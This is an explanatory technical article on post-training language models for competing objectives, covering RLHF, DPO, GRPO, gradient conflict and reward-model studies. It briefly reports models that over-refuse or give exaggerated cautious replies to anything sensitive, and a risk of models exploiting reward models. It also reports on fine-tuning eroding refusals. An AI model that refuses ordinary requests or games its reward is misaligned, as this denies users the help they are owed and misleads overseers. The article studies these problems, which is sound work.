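# Training language models on competing alignment objectives together or separately

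## The objectives and how a model is trained on them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a large collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, in which they pursue several aims at once. For example, Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude models to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world".

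An alignment aim becomes an objective once someone expresses it as a number that training can raise or lower. The relevant objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and calibration. Training for one can undo the effects of training for another, so developers have to decide whether to train on them together or separately.

### How each objective becomes a number

Helpfulness scores usually start from comparisons between responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to talk with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two responses at every turn. They left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition. An AI model can also make the comparisons. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had an earlier model judge each pair of answers four times, with the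 answers in random order, and kept only the 66,000 pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point.

For harmlessness, Bai and colleagues collected a second dataset in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. DeepSeek-AI instead used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". A comparison only ranks two answers, both of which may be dangerous. Labelling assesses each answer by itself, but a flat refusal can be labelled safe as easily as a careful reply. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains a harm score on both comparisons and labels of −1 and +1.

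Honesty is harder to define. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) separates epistemic honesty (admitting what one does not know) from interactive honesty (staying objective and not spreading misinformation). Training often checks factual correctness instead. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI used rules to compare the model's final answer with the known one. A lucky guess passes such a check, while a frank "I don't know" fails. Bai and colleagues told the workers who compared responses that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses containing broken links.

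Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, count calibration as part of honesty, so an assistant that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Calibration deserves separate treatment because it is scored differently. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if it states low confidence when it is wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The Brier score is the squared gap $(q-c)^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected penalty is

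$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. A model with a 70% chance of being right incurs 0.21 on average if it states 0.7, and 0.30 if it states certainty. Scores with this property are known as proper scoring rules. Damani and colleagues subtract the penalty from a correctness reward, giving $R=c-(q-c)^2$, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination. To measure calibration over a whole test set, researchers commonly sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps weighted by bin size. This is the expected calibration error.

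Suppose a user with a bad headache has already taken the maximum daily dose of paracetamol and asks how many more tablets would be dangerous. A rater comparing answers for helpfulness may well prefer a specific number. A safety labeller may fail any answer that contains a number and pass a refusal. To be honest, the model can't refuse by claiming not to know something it can state, and it can't give one firm threshold either, because the dangerous dose varies between people. To be calibrated, it should express 60% confidence in a figure that has a 60% chance of being right, which a worried person may not find very useful. A reply that tells the user to take no more, explains that the limit varies and advises ringing a poisons line now might do tolerably on all four objectives, but it would not necessarily score highest on any of them.

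### Parameters, loss and gradient

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The model that Damani and colleagues trained has about seven billion. Write them all as one long vector $\theta$. A loss $L(\theta)$ is a number that is lower when the model does better on some batch of examples; a reward is the same thing with the sign reversed. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves a small distance the other way:

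$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training repeats this over many batches. Since the objectives usually share the same parameters, a step for one of them also moves the others, and if two gradients have a negative inner product (gradient conflict), a small step along one alone makes the other objective worse.

### Imitation and reward models

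Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss for an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

This is the same loss used in the original training on web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that only the data and the masking differ. The prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. Developers can train for an objective only through their choice of examples. To make a model more harmless, they add well-written refusals to the training data, but the loss does not mark any answer as bad.

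Comparisons supply that missing information, and a reward model turns them into a score. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links scores to choices. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the scores to a dataset of choices means minimizing

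$$L_R=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. Only differences count, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A developer can train one reward model on mixed comparisons or one for each objective.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, the reward model or a rule scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, however, and a model that moves far from there can collect high scores for poor answers. Developers therefore penalize distance from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning:

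$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started, so even training on a single reward involves a trade-off between increasing the reward and staying close to the starting model.

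Early work mostly used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which trains a second large network to predict the reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and judges each against the rest. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, answer $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

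Take four answers and a reward of 1 for a correct one. If two are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is, it gets about +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The update then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the answers. Clipping removes the incentive to keep raising a good answer's probability, or lowering a bad one's, once it has changed by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its value under $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

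Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, because it enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers score alike. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division. Subtracting the mean also has an effect when the rewards for several objectives are added together. If every answer in a group is equally safe, the safety reward raises all the scores by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels it.

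The drift penalty varies a good deal. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, set $\beta$ to 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. Damani and colleagues used GRPO with no penalty.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. They start from the penalized objective above, whose exact solution is

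$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

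$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w-s_l)\big)\right],\qquad s_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ measure how far the model has raised or lowered the probability of the preferred and the rejected answer, compared with the reference model.

A step on this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A pair's weight in the step depends on how wrongly the model currently orders the two answers, relative to the reference model. The two models are identical at the start, so every pair has weight ½. The weight shrinks towards zero as training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

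*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several objectives by giving each its own DPO loss, with its own preferred and rejected answers. Two datasets can then rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. In the paracetamol case, a helpfulness dataset might rank the plain figure above the refusal, while a harmlessness dataset might rank the refusal higher. The two gradients on that pair would then be exactly opposite at the first training step.

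### Pareto optimality

With several losses $f_1,\dots,f_m$, usually no single model is best on all of them. Chen and colleagues use the standard definitions, in which one setting of the parameters dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and strictly better on at least one. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such settings.

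Suppose model A has a helpfulness loss of 0.4 and a harmlessness loss of 0.6, model B has 0.6 and 0.3, and model C has 0.6 and 0.6. Both A and B dominate C, because each has a lower loss on one objective and the same loss on the other. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much each objective matters.

Gradients describe the losses only near the current parameters, so the theory of training methods often relies on a weaker condition than Pareto optimality. A point is Pareto critical if no direction reduces every loss at once to first order. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one, is zero. Every Pareto optimal point in the interior of the parameter space is Pareto critical, but a critical point need not be optimal. Both terms are relative to the chosen losses, so a model on the Pareto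 front for two training losses may be far from the front for human ratings of its answers.

### Joint and separated training

In joint training, all the objectives shape every update of the same parameters. The simplest method combines the losses or rewards into one number, most often a weighted sum (scalarization). DeepSeek-AI did roughly this late in training, adding together rule-based rewards for reasoning, reward-model scores for general prompts and a bonus for staying in one language. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and received only that set's reward, so the batch combined those two objectives but the score of any one answer did not.

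Separated training trains the objectives at different times, in different parameters, on different parts of the output or in different models. Gradient surgery is a halfway case. It computes each objective's gradient separately and alters the gradients before combining them, as Chen and colleagues do with their DPO losses. It counts as joint training because every objective still shapes every update.

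Separating objectives in the parameters means giving each one its own weights on top of a shared network. These weights may be an extra output layer (a head) or a small set added to the network (an adapter).

Objectives can also be separated by the part of the output they apply to. Damani and colleagues' models write their answer and their confidence in different tagged parts of the response, although one total reward covers both. DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness on the final summary alone and safety on the whole response, including the reasoning before it.

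Objectives can be separated in time by training in stages. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, run DPO on one objective, then train the resulting model with DPO on a second. They also reset the reference model to the first stage's result, so the second stage measures drift from there. Later training can cause forgetting, the loss of behaviour learned earlier. In practice, training recipes combine stages with joint training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning and another round of supervised fine-tuning before a stage that added rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked teaching the model to exploit the reward model.

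Finally, developers can train whole models separately and combine them, either by merging their weights or by training one final model to match several specialist teachers on outputs the final model generates. Lambert describes the second method as popular by 2026, though far from universal, and reports that Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Most of these specialists cover skills such as coding, not the four objectives above. Developers can also keep the models separate in use. For comparison with their own method, Damani and colleagues trained one model to answer and a second to estimate the chance that the first was right, which meant training and running two large models.

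## When two objectives pull the parameters in opposite directions

Let $g_i=\nabla L_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of objective $i$'s loss, and suppose a training step moves the parameters by $-s\,d$, where $d$ is some direction and $s$ a positive step size. A Taylor expansion gives the loss after the step:

$$L_i(\theta-s\,d)=L_i(\theta)-s\,g_i\cdot d+\tfrac{s^2}{2}\,d^\top H_i\,d+\dots$$

The matrix $H_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient changes as the parameters move. If $s$ is small enough, the squared term is negligible and loss $i$ changes by about $-s\,g_i\cdot d$, so it falls when the inner product is positive and rises when it is negative. A step along objective 1 alone has $d=g_1$ and changes loss 2 by about $-s\,g_2\cdot g_1$, which is why gradient conflict is defined as a negative inner product between the two gradients.

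How small the step must be depends on the curvature. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives a bound. If an objective's gradient $g_i$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, a step of size $s$ along $d$ improves the objective by at least $s\,g_i\cdot d-\tfrac{K}{2}s^2\|d\|^2$. The objective therefore improves for any positive $s$ below $2\,g_i\cdot d/(K\|d\|^2)$. This limit shrinks to zero as $d$ gets closer to perpendicular to $g_i$.

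### Two examples

Joint training follows a combination of the gradients, which can lower both losses even when the gradients conflict. Take $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.5,1)$. Their inner product is −0.5, so a descent step along $g_1$ alone, with step size $s$, would raise loss 2 by $0.5s$. The sum is $d=(0.5,1)$, with $g_1\cdot d=0.5$ and $g_2\cdot d=0.75$, so a step along $d$ lowers loss 1 by $0.5s$ and loss 2 by $0.75s$. The conflict only slows progress here, since a step along its own gradient would lower loss 1 by $s$ or loss 2 by $1.25s$.

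Now let $g_2=(-2,1)$. The sum is $d=(-1,1)$, so $g_1\cdot d=-1$ and $g_2\cdot d=3$. Loss 2 falls by $3s$ while loss 1 rises by $s$.

The usual measure of conflict is the cosine similarity, the inner product after removing the gradients' lengths:

$$\cos\phi=\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle $\phi$ between $g_1$ and $g_2$ runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. A step along $g_1+g_2$ lowers loss 1 when $\|g_1\|^2+g_1\cdot g_2>0$, or equivalently $\cos\phi>-\|g_1\|/\|g_2\|$. In the first example the cosine is −0.45 and the ratio of lengths is 0.89, so loss 1 falls. In the second the cosine is −0.89 and the ratio is 0.45, so loss 1 rises. Because the cosine is never below −1, an unweighted sum of two gradients can, to first order, harm only the objective whose gradient is shorter.

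Conflicting gradients therefore don't always cause harm, and when they do, changing their relative sizes can remove it. In the second example, giving loss 2 a weight between 0.4 and 0.5 makes both losses fall again, though slowly. Weights that lower both losses exist for any two gradients that are not exactly opposite.

### Conflict, unequal sizes and curvature

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied networks that learn several image or robot-control tasks at once. They wrote that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own", because following the average gradient still lowers the average loss. They judge damage by the sum of the losses, which falls by $2s$ in the second example above. By their standard that step is good, but a developer who can't accept any loss of harmlessness would disagree.

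Serious damage to the sum, they hypothesized, needs three conditions at once, which they call the "tragic triad". The gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the curvature is high. They measure the similarity in size by

$$\Phi=\frac{2\|g_1\|\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2},$$

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge (0.99 and 0.75 in the two examples). For the curvature they take $g^\top H g$, where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and second derivatives of the summed loss, averaged over the path of the step.

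The larger gradient dominates the step, and curvature can make the first-order rule overstate how much that gradient's objective improves. Suppose loss 2 in the second example has a second derivative of 50 along the first axis, with no other curvature. For a step of $s=0.1$, the rule predicts that loss 2 falls by 0.3. The squared term adds back $\tfrac12\times0.01\times50=0.25$, so loss 2 actually falls by 0.05. Loss 1 still rises by 0.1, so the sum gets worse. With $s=0.01$, loss 2 falls by 0.0275 and loss 1 rises by 0.01, so the sum improves. A lower learning rate can therefore keep the sum improving, but it slows training and does not stop loss 1 from rising.

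Yu and colleagues support the hypothesis with a theorem about PCGrad, their algorithm for removing the conflicting part of each gradient. If the three conditions hold strongly enough, one PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than an ordinary gradient step would. The theorem also requires a learning rate of at least $2/\ell$, where $\ell\|g\|^2$ is a lower bound on the curvature. The second-order formula shows that an ordinary step at such a rate would not lower the summed loss, so the guarantee covers only learning rates that are too high for plain gradient descent.

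Yu and colleagues took their measurements during the first 100 iterations of training on two simulated robot tasks, reaching and pressing a button. Curvature stayed positive and grew. Among the steps with conflict, many combined strong conflict with gradients of unequal size until PCGrad began to solve the second task, after which fewer did. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it could also arise simply because learning the second task changes the gradients. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) describes the triad as something they "postulate", which seems fair.

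*When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports all three conditions in an image model trained on a plain sum of two losses, with a curvature around $10^6$. That number is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the scale of the loss. The gradient appears twice in the definition above and the second derivatives once, so doubling the loss multiplies the curvature by eight.

### Damage without conflict

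An update can also harm an objective whose gradient is perpendicular to the update. The first-order term is then zero, leaving the second-order term $\tfrac{s^2}{2}d^\top H_i d$. This matters most for an objective that earlier training has already brought close to its optimum. Its gradient is almost zero, and so is its inner product with every direction, so the first-order rule can't be used to predict which updates will harm it. At an exact minimum, the second-order term can't be negative, and every small move either leaves the objective unchanged or makes it worse.

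For example, let $L_1=\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2)$, with the parameters at its minimum $(0,0)$. Suppose training on a second objective moves them by 0.1. A move along $y$ raises $L_1$ by 0.005, while a move along $x$ raises it by 0.5. The gradient of $L_1$ is zero at the minimum, so it can't be used to tell these moves apart beforehand. After the move along $x$, the gradient is $(10,0)$ and another step in the same direction would conflict with it, but the loss has already risen.

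Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* to explain why fine-tuning on harmless material, such as maths problems, can weaken a model's refusals. They assume that the aligned model is exactly optimal for each alignment skill. A parameter change $\Delta\theta$ then increases the loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly moving the parameters in each direction changes the model's output probabilities. In their account, $F$ is large along a few directions and close to zero along the rest.

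That might seem reassuring. A random direction in a space of $n$ parameters has only about $k/n$ of its squared length inside a given set of $k$ perpendicular directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and seven billion parameters, the share is about one part in seven million. Springer and colleagues answer that fine-tuning does not move at random and does not keep to a straight line. Write $g$ for the fine-tuning gradient at the start and $\nabla g$ for its derivative. After training time $t$ the parameters have moved by

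$$-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+\dots$$

The first-order term may avoid the sensitive directions while the second-order term bends the path into them. Movement in those directions then grows like $t^2$. The damage is quadratic in that movement, so it grows like $t^4$ and is barely visible at first, then increases rapidly.

The $t^4$ law follows only if the fine-tuning loss bends the path in this way, which the theorem assumes. Springer and colleagues did not measure the bending, because that takes too much compute for a language model. They found that $F$ was concentrated in few directions in models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. They also evaluated the quadratic form on the weight changes from seven fine-tuning datasets. When fine-tuning trained all the weights, the form's value was mostly higher for the datasets that made the models more harmful, with one exception. There was no clear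 relation when fine-tuning trained only LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added to the network. These results support the quadratic formula better than they support the account of drift.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that alignment makes the safety curvature smaller and flatter, though still concentrated in few directions, which complicates the picture of a sharp and brittle optimum. Fine-tuning on harmless data then sharpens the curvature again, mainly in late layers. If so, curvature measured before fine-tuning may be a poor predictor of how fragile the model will become during it.

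Two studies of language models found interference between objectives despite seeing little conflict between them. In their two-stage DPO runs, Bhandari and colleagues found nearly perpendicular gradients in every setting where they measured them. Yet after the second stage of one run, the model beat the base model on only 55.4% of first-objective pairs, down from 66.1%. They suggest indirect drift or a difference in the strength of the training signals as the cause. Drift could do damage through curvature, but they did not measure curvature.

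Lu and Jiang rewarded models jointly for accuracy, clarity and conciseness on maths problems. Cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly non-negative and moved towards zero, but one model's test accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and ended at 0.36. The same model trained on accuracy alone ended at 0.54. The fall is odd because, if no two gradients conflict, any positively weighted sum has a non-negative inner product with each of them, and the first-order rule predicts that nothing gets worse. Long steps, noisy gradients or a gap between training reward and test accuracy could each explain it. Lu and Jiang's own covariance rule for rewards, also first-order, does not.

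### Opposite labels on the same pair

When two DPO objectives rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, their gradients on that pair are exactly opposite at the start of training and keep opposite directions throughout, whatever the network. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) defines the preference-pair conflict rate as the fraction of jointly labelled pairs on which two objectives disagree.

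Let $a$ and $b$ be two answers to the same prompt, and let

$$u=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right]$$

be the scaled log-ratio, which is positive when training has shifted the model towards $a$. Objective 1 prefers $a$, so its DPO loss is $L_1=-\log\sigma(u)$. Objective 2 prefers $b$, so its loss is $L_2=-\log\sigma(-u)$. Differentiating gives

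$$\nabla L_1=-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla u,\qquad \nabla L_2=\sigma(u)\,\nabla u.$$

Both are multiples of the same vector $\nabla u$, with opposite signs, so their cosine is −1 at every point in training. Their lengths are equal only at $u=0$. As the model moves towards $a$, objective 1's gradient shrinks and objective 2's grows. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ the combined gradient is

$$\big(w_2\,\sigma(u)-w_1\,\sigma(-u)\big)\nabla u.$$

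Since $\sigma(u)/\sigma(-u)=e^u$, it vanishes at $u=\ln(w_1/w_2)$. The weighted loss is convex in $u$, so this is its only minimum.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the pair settles at $u=\ln 4\approx1.39$. Loss 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.22, and loss 2 rises from 0.69 to 1.61. The implied probability of preferring $a$ is $\sigma(\ln 4)=0.8$, as if four judges in five had chosen $a$. With equal weights, the pair settles at $u=0$, where the model's relative preference between the two answers matches the reference model's.

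This compromise affects only the relative probability of $a$ and $b$, and gives the model no example of a third answer that would satisfy both objectives. It can also strongly favour one answer. With $\beta=0.1$, $u=\ln4$ means training has multiplied the odds of $a$ against $b$ by $4^{10}$, or about a million. In the paracetamol case, a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness would push the model overwhelmingly from the refusal towards the bare figure.

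*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses the same formula in the context of labelling errors. To allow for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong labels, the loss gives weight $1-\varepsilon$ to a pair as labelled and $\varepsilon$ to the pair reversed. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, its gradient is zero at a margin of $\ln 4$. Mislabelling 20% of pairs therefore has the same effect on training as deliberately giving a competing objective 20% of the weight.

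Preference pairs in which objectives favor different responses are common in some datasets. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 54% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, which rates general answer quality, 12% of pairs had conflicts among three objectives and 18% among five. When they trained on equal-sized samples with 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% conflicting pairs, results on both objectives got worse as the share rose.

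Opposing gradients can't be the whole explanation, though. One of the two methods in that experiment trains a separate model for each objective and then averages the models' weights, so no update used both labels. The samples with few conflicts also had a drawback, since changing the weights on the objectives then moved the model over a narrower range of trade-offs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses the same labelling budget to compare a method for choosing which pairs to label with a version that excludes conflicting pairs. It concludes that informative conflicts can be useful training data, so discarding them may be a mistake.

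### Different prompts

When the objectives have separate prompts, the algebra no longer implies a conflict. In the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bhandari and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of prompts overlapped, and they found no pair with reversed labels. With separate prompts, the DPO gradients point along $\nabla u$ for two different pairs, and whether they conflict depends on what the network shares between the prompts. For example, a model could learn to answer a question about baking in full and to refuse one about explosives. The objectives interfere if learning to refuse the explosives question also makes the model more reluctant to answer the baking question.

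More capacity can remove this kind of conflict in principle. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses linear networks with a shared layer and a separate output for each task. When the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task can reach its own lowest training loss at once, so the Pareto front is a single point, though the gradients may still conflict during training. A narrower layer makes the tasks compete. Extra width does not help with a reversed pair, where one objective improves when $u$ rises and the other improves when it falls.

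### What a measured cosine can show

Researchers estimate gradients from batches of examples, and the sampling noise pulls the cosine towards zero. Suppose each estimate is the true gradient plus independent noise with mean zero, and the noise has $k$ times the squared length of the true gradient. On average the noise leaves the inner product unchanged, but it multiplies each squared length by $1+k$. The measured cosine is then roughly

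$$\frac{\cos\phi}{1+k}.$$

With $k=9$, a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as about −0.05. A batch ten times larger cuts $k$ to 0.9 and gives about −0.26. Comparing two independent batches for the same objective shows how much noise shrinks the cosine. Their true cosine is 1, so at $k=9$ they should give about 0.1, and dividing −0.05 by 0.1 recovers −0.5. Without that comparison, a measured cosine near zero may mean the gradients are perpendicular or just noisy. The formula fails if both objectives use the same examples, because their errors may then be correlated.

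The choice of parameters also matters, because the inner product sums over all of them and a large agreement in some can hide a small conflict in others. The gradients $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.8, yet they have opposite signs in the second parameter. Bhandari and colleagues included only the LoRA parameters, during the second stage, and call their evidence "suggestive" for this reason. They also estimated the first objective's gradient from one fixed batch, whose sampling error does not average out over the run.

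When conflict is measured may matter most. At a Pareto critical point, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so two nonzero gradients there must be exactly opposite. Rising conflict can therefore mean that training has reached the real trade-off between the objectives. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning outside language models, found that negative cosines between gradients became much more frequent once the agent reached the Pareto front, so a measurement from early in training would have missed most of them. In one environment, their frequency often levelled off at 30% to 55% of training steps.

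Even an accurate cosine leaves out the gradients' lengths and the curvature. It may also describe the wrong direction, because the $d$ in the first-order rule is the update the optimizer applies, and common optimizers such as Adam rescale each parameter's step using past gradients. Applying that update and re-measuring each loss on held-out examples accounts for all of this, with one extra evaluation per objective.

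## Helpfulness against harmlessness

Helping a user get into somebody else's email account does harm, but most everyday requests raise no such conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In 2022, Bai and colleagues measured how this partial conflict affects training. Later studies still use their dataset of comparisons, known as HH-RLHF.

### Separate data, mixed reward models

After each comparison in HH-RLHF, the conversation continued with the response that the worker had picked. Workers picked the more helpful response on the helpfulness task. On the harmlessness task they picked the more harmful one, because Bai and colleagues wanted to explore the model's weaknesses fully. In early trials, some workers had found it confusing to provoke a model while picking its least harmful response. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later rounds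 added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues kept the helpfulness and harmlessness data separate, so they could vary the mixture. They trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each on 42,000 comparisons, and raised the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would prefer the less harmful answer half the time, so the models trained only on helpfulness had learned something that made them prefer the more harmful one.

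Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could do well on both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Changing the weights on the two losses gave a similar result. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a mixed reward model in effect classifies the request first and then scores the answer accordingly, which a larger network can do better. The trade-off doesn't seem to be a general result of training on two things at once, because adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture didn't make large reward models worse at either task.

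A different problem appeared in reinforcement learning at an earlier stage of the project, when many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. A refusal is easy to learn and scores well on a harmful request, and beyond the first turn the data contained no sophisticated replies to such requests, because workers had always continued the conversation with the worse response. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. For future datasets, they recommended that workers choose the best response, so that a model could learn to explain why a request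 is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

### Small reward models and their neurons

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) returned to HH-RLHF to study what happens inside a mixed reward model. They trained 54 reward models from six GPT-2 and SmolLM2 base models, training each base model on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, with three random seeds for each. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of Bai and colleagues' largest.

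The tests help explain why single-objective models do worse than chance. Each kind had mostly learned to favour answering or refusing, whatever the request. On dangerous requests, the helpful-only models scored the refusal above the harmful answer 0.2% of the time, and the harmless-only models did so 96% of the time. On innocent questions that sound alarming, the harmless-only models scored the proper answer above a refusal 6% of the time, and the helpful-only models did so 91% of the time. The mixed models got 42% of the dangerous requests and 64% of the innocent ones right.

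Those averages hide a strong effect of size in the SmolLM2 family:

| Accuracy (%) | 135M | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model on held-out helpfulness data | 70.3 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| Harmless-only model on held-out harmlessness data | 70.6 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| Mixed model on both | 64.4 | 68.5 | 73.2 |
| Mixed model on dangerous requests | 15.3 | 35.7 | 69.0 |
| Mixed model on alarming but innocent questions | 66.1 | 67.3 | 68.1 |

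Mixing lowered scores by about six points at 135 million parameters and about one point at 1.7 billion. The larger models refused dangerous requests far more reliably without refusing harmless ones more often, as Bai and colleagues' classification idea would predict. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, although results for the largest varied a lot between seeds.

Tanwar and Atanasova summarize the damage with "behavioural retention", which is the share of test items the mixed model gets right among those that at least one of the two single-objective models gets right. Retention averaged 0.57 on chat and reasoning tests and 0.62 on safety tests, and they conclude that behaviour transfers poorly to mixed models.

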